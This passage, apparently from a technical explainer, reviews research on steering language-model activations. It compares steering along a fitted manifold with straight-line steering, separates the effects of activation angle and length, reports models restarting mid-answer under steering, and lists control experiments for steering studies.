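If the loop were a perfect circle of radius 1, Monday and Thursday would be 154 degrees apart. The midpoint of the straight path between them would be 0.22 from the centre, far from the points for all seven days. The midpoint along the curve would lie between Tuesday and Wednesday.

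The researchers took 50 steps along each path. The model's preferred answer moved through the days in order along the curve, but probability jumped between days that are not neighbours along the straight path. Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, a summary of the work, shows that the straight path also raised the probability of words that aren't days.

To measure how unnatural the outputs were, Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a second curve, this time through the model's ordinary output probabilities. At each step they calculated

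$$-\log\sum_i\sqrt{p_i\,q_i},$$

where $p$ is the steered output and $q$ is the nearest point on this second curve. The value is zero when the two match. The table shows the sum over all 50 steps.

| Task | Along the curve | Straight |
|---|---|---|
| Days of the week | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

On average, straight steering scored about 2.8 times as high as steering along the curve. For days of the week, though, both totals are small. The straight path's total of 0.93 is about 0.02 per step, or a 98% overlap with natural output, so most of that path must have produced nearly normal probabilities. The difference is more serious for ages, where the overlap was about 76% on the straight path and 90% along the curve.

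The two methods also differed in how much of the activation they replaced. Straight steering replaced all of it, while manifold steering replaced only the 64 main dimensions and kept the rest of each prompt's own activation. Some of manifold steering's advantage may therefore come from preserving information about the prompt. A straight path within the same 64 dimensions would be a fairer baseline.

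Wurgaft and colleagues chose a late layer, at a relative depth of 0.88, so that the model would have finished forming the concept. They didn't compare depths, so we can't tell from their results whether curvature is a bigger problem in the middle layers. Fitting the curve also requires labelled examples and, for most of their tasks, a known order. They leave open whether the method extends to refusal or sycophancy, where neither the order nor the shape is obvious.

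A researcher who can't fit a curve to the network's natural activations can still increase the strength of a straight-line intervention in small steps and look for signs that it has left the curve. If the behaviour should change gradually but the output skips intermediate values or passes through unrelated words, the intervention has probably produced activations that the network wouldn't produce naturally.

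### Angle and length

Adding a vector usually changes an activation's length as well as its direction. Adding a vector of length 50 at right angles to an activation of length 100 increases the activation's length to 112 and gives it a cosine of 0.45 with the steering direction. For an activation of length 200, the cosine is only 0.24, so the same steering vector can steer some tokens much more than others.

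*A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) studied the two effects separately in seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Uneven steering is a greater risk in some models than in others. Three quarters of the way through the layers, the length of the last prompt token's activation had a standard deviation of 8% of the mean in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 53% in Gemma-2-9B.

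The first experiment tested whether models represent truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity through the direction or the length of their activations. Linear classifiers performed almost equally well on whole activations and on activations rescaled to unit length. On one sentiment dataset in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, accuracy was 92.5% with whole activations and 92.4% with rescaled ones. Classifiers given only the length scored between 45% and 58% across all the models and datasets, close to guessing.

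The activations' length still affected text quality. Aparin and Gaintseva rotated every activation to a chosen cosine similarity with the steering direction, then either kept its original length or increased it by 20%. The table shows the average improvement on the target task, in percentage points, and perplexity on unrelated text as a multiple of the unsteered model's.

| Cosine | Task gain, same length | Task gain, 20% longer | Perplexity, same length | Perplexity, 20% longer |
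|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 1.10 | 1.12 |
| 0.3 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 1.71 | 1.69 |
| 0.5 | 6.7 | 7.3 | 7.98 | 6.21 |
| 0.7 | 3.5 | 4.8 | 151.8 | 83.5 |

At a cosine of 0.7, the extra length nearly halved the perplexity but still left it at 83 times its normal level, which makes the model useless. At 0.3, steering had already achieved most of its benefit, and length made almost no difference. The sharp rise in perplexity between 0.3 and 0.5 is a more useful warning sign, as task performance improves by only about a point over that range.

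Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a longer activation has more room for information besides the steered concept. But lengthening an activation enlarges all its parts equally, and the blocks of most current models rescale their input anyway. Alternatively, the later layers' additions may become smaller relative to the longer activation, which would limit the damage if those layers respond badly to it. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

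They also steered every model at three quarters of its depth, so the balance between angle and length could differ in the middle layers. A researcher can check for uneven steering at any layer by recording the average cosine after the push, its spread across tokens, and the ratio of new to old length.

### Recovery in the middle of an answer

During a long answer, a model can return to the original task while the steering vector is still active. This recovery happens in the text, so it differs from a change that fades across layers. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* measured how often this recovery happens.

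The researchers asked five models 38 practical questions, such as how to fold a fitted sheet, and steered every token of the answer towards an unrelated sparse-autoencoder feature. They tuned the strength for each feature so that first attempts would score about 30 out of 100. A judge model looked for explicit restarts, such as "wait, that's not right", and scored each attempt separately. In one case, Llama-3.3-70B began explaining probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying down, wrote that it had made a mistake, and started again. The score rose from 0 on the first attempt to 75 on the second.

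| Model | Layer steered | Relative depth | Layers remaining | Answers that restarted and improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 33 | 0.41 | 47 | 3.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19 | 0.59 | 13 | Below 1% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 22 | 0.48 | 24 | Below 1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 26 | 0.62 | 16 | Below 1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 16 | 0.62 | 10 | Below 1% |

Without steering, the models never restarted in 7,892 answers. The effect doesn't depend on sparse autoencoders, since Llama-3.3-70B still restarted at a rate of 3.6% when steered with vectors from random Wikipedia articles.

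The table can't show that larger models resist more, because the largest model also had by far the most layers left after the intervention. The researchers chose the layers for Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-2-27B partly because resistance appeared there, so the 3.8% is not an estimate for a typical layer, and the study can't show at which depth resistance is strongest.

The restart seems to depend mostly on the text already written. When the researchers gave an unsteered Llama-3.3-70B the off-topic beginning of a steered answer, it restarted in 7 to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of these restarts improved the answer. In a matched comparison, the steered model restarted in only 2 to 3% of cases, and about half of these restarts improved the answer. Off-topic text can therefore trigger a restart even if the model detects nothing unusual in its activations.

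How the model stays on topic afterwards is harder to explain. The researchers compared continuations under steering in 447 cases where Llama-3.3-70B had recovered. The average score was 8.7 when the model started from scratch, 30.4 when it continued an on-topic passage written without steering, and 54.5 for the text that followed its own correction. They conclude that on-topic context explains only about half of the improvement. Some of the rest may be a selection effect, because they chose these cases for their successful corrections, while the other two conditions used new continuations.

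Recovery was most common slightly below the strength that brought first attempts down to 30 points. Weaker interventions caused little drift, and stronger ones made the text repetitive. Someone looking for the weakest effective strength could end up in the range where recovery is most likely. A prompt telling Llama-3.3-70B to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off-topic raised the recovery rate from 3.8% to 14.8%.

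These figures include only recoveries marked by an explicit statement in the answer. The researchers tried using a judge to detect recoveries without one, but it gave an average of 8.2 out of 10 to answers that a human rated 3.3, so they did not use it for their results. A simple check is to score the beginning and end of each answer separately, because a single score for the whole answer can make a strong effect followed by a recovery look like a moderate effect throughout.

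### Controls

Four controls catch most of the other errors:

- A random vector of equal length, added at the same layer and tokens, catches effects that any push of that size would cause. It is a lenient test, because random directions tend to do less damage than directions in which activations vary a lot. When Aparin and Gaintseva turned part of the activation by 0.2 radians without changing its length or its angle to the steering direction, perplexity rose by 15 to 21% for random directions and by 32 to 43% for high-variance ones, though they ran few such tests. Vectors from unrelated text, like the Wikipedia ones, make a stricter comparison.
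- A neighbouring layer, with the strength adjusted in the same way, catches a layer that won by chance or has some local peculiarity. A large effect at layer 16 that disappears at layers 15 and 17 needs an explanation before anyone draws conclusions about the middle of the network.
- Capability and fluency tests on unrelated material catch general damage, including the trade-off between behaviour and ability. They need enough questions. With 300 questions and an accuracy of 70%, the standard error is 2.6 points, so a small loss can go unnoticed. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) warns that steering one behaviour can change many others, so the tests should include some behaviours that ought to stay the same.
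- Long generations, alongside single tokens, catch recovery and a gradual loss of coherence. If a model recovers in 3.8% of answers, a researcher needs about 78 answers for a 95% chance of seeing it happen even once.

A hidden pathway like the one in the B1 example could pass all four. To find it, a researcher has to look for units that activate only under steering, and to repeat the behavioural test in contexts not used to choose the vector.
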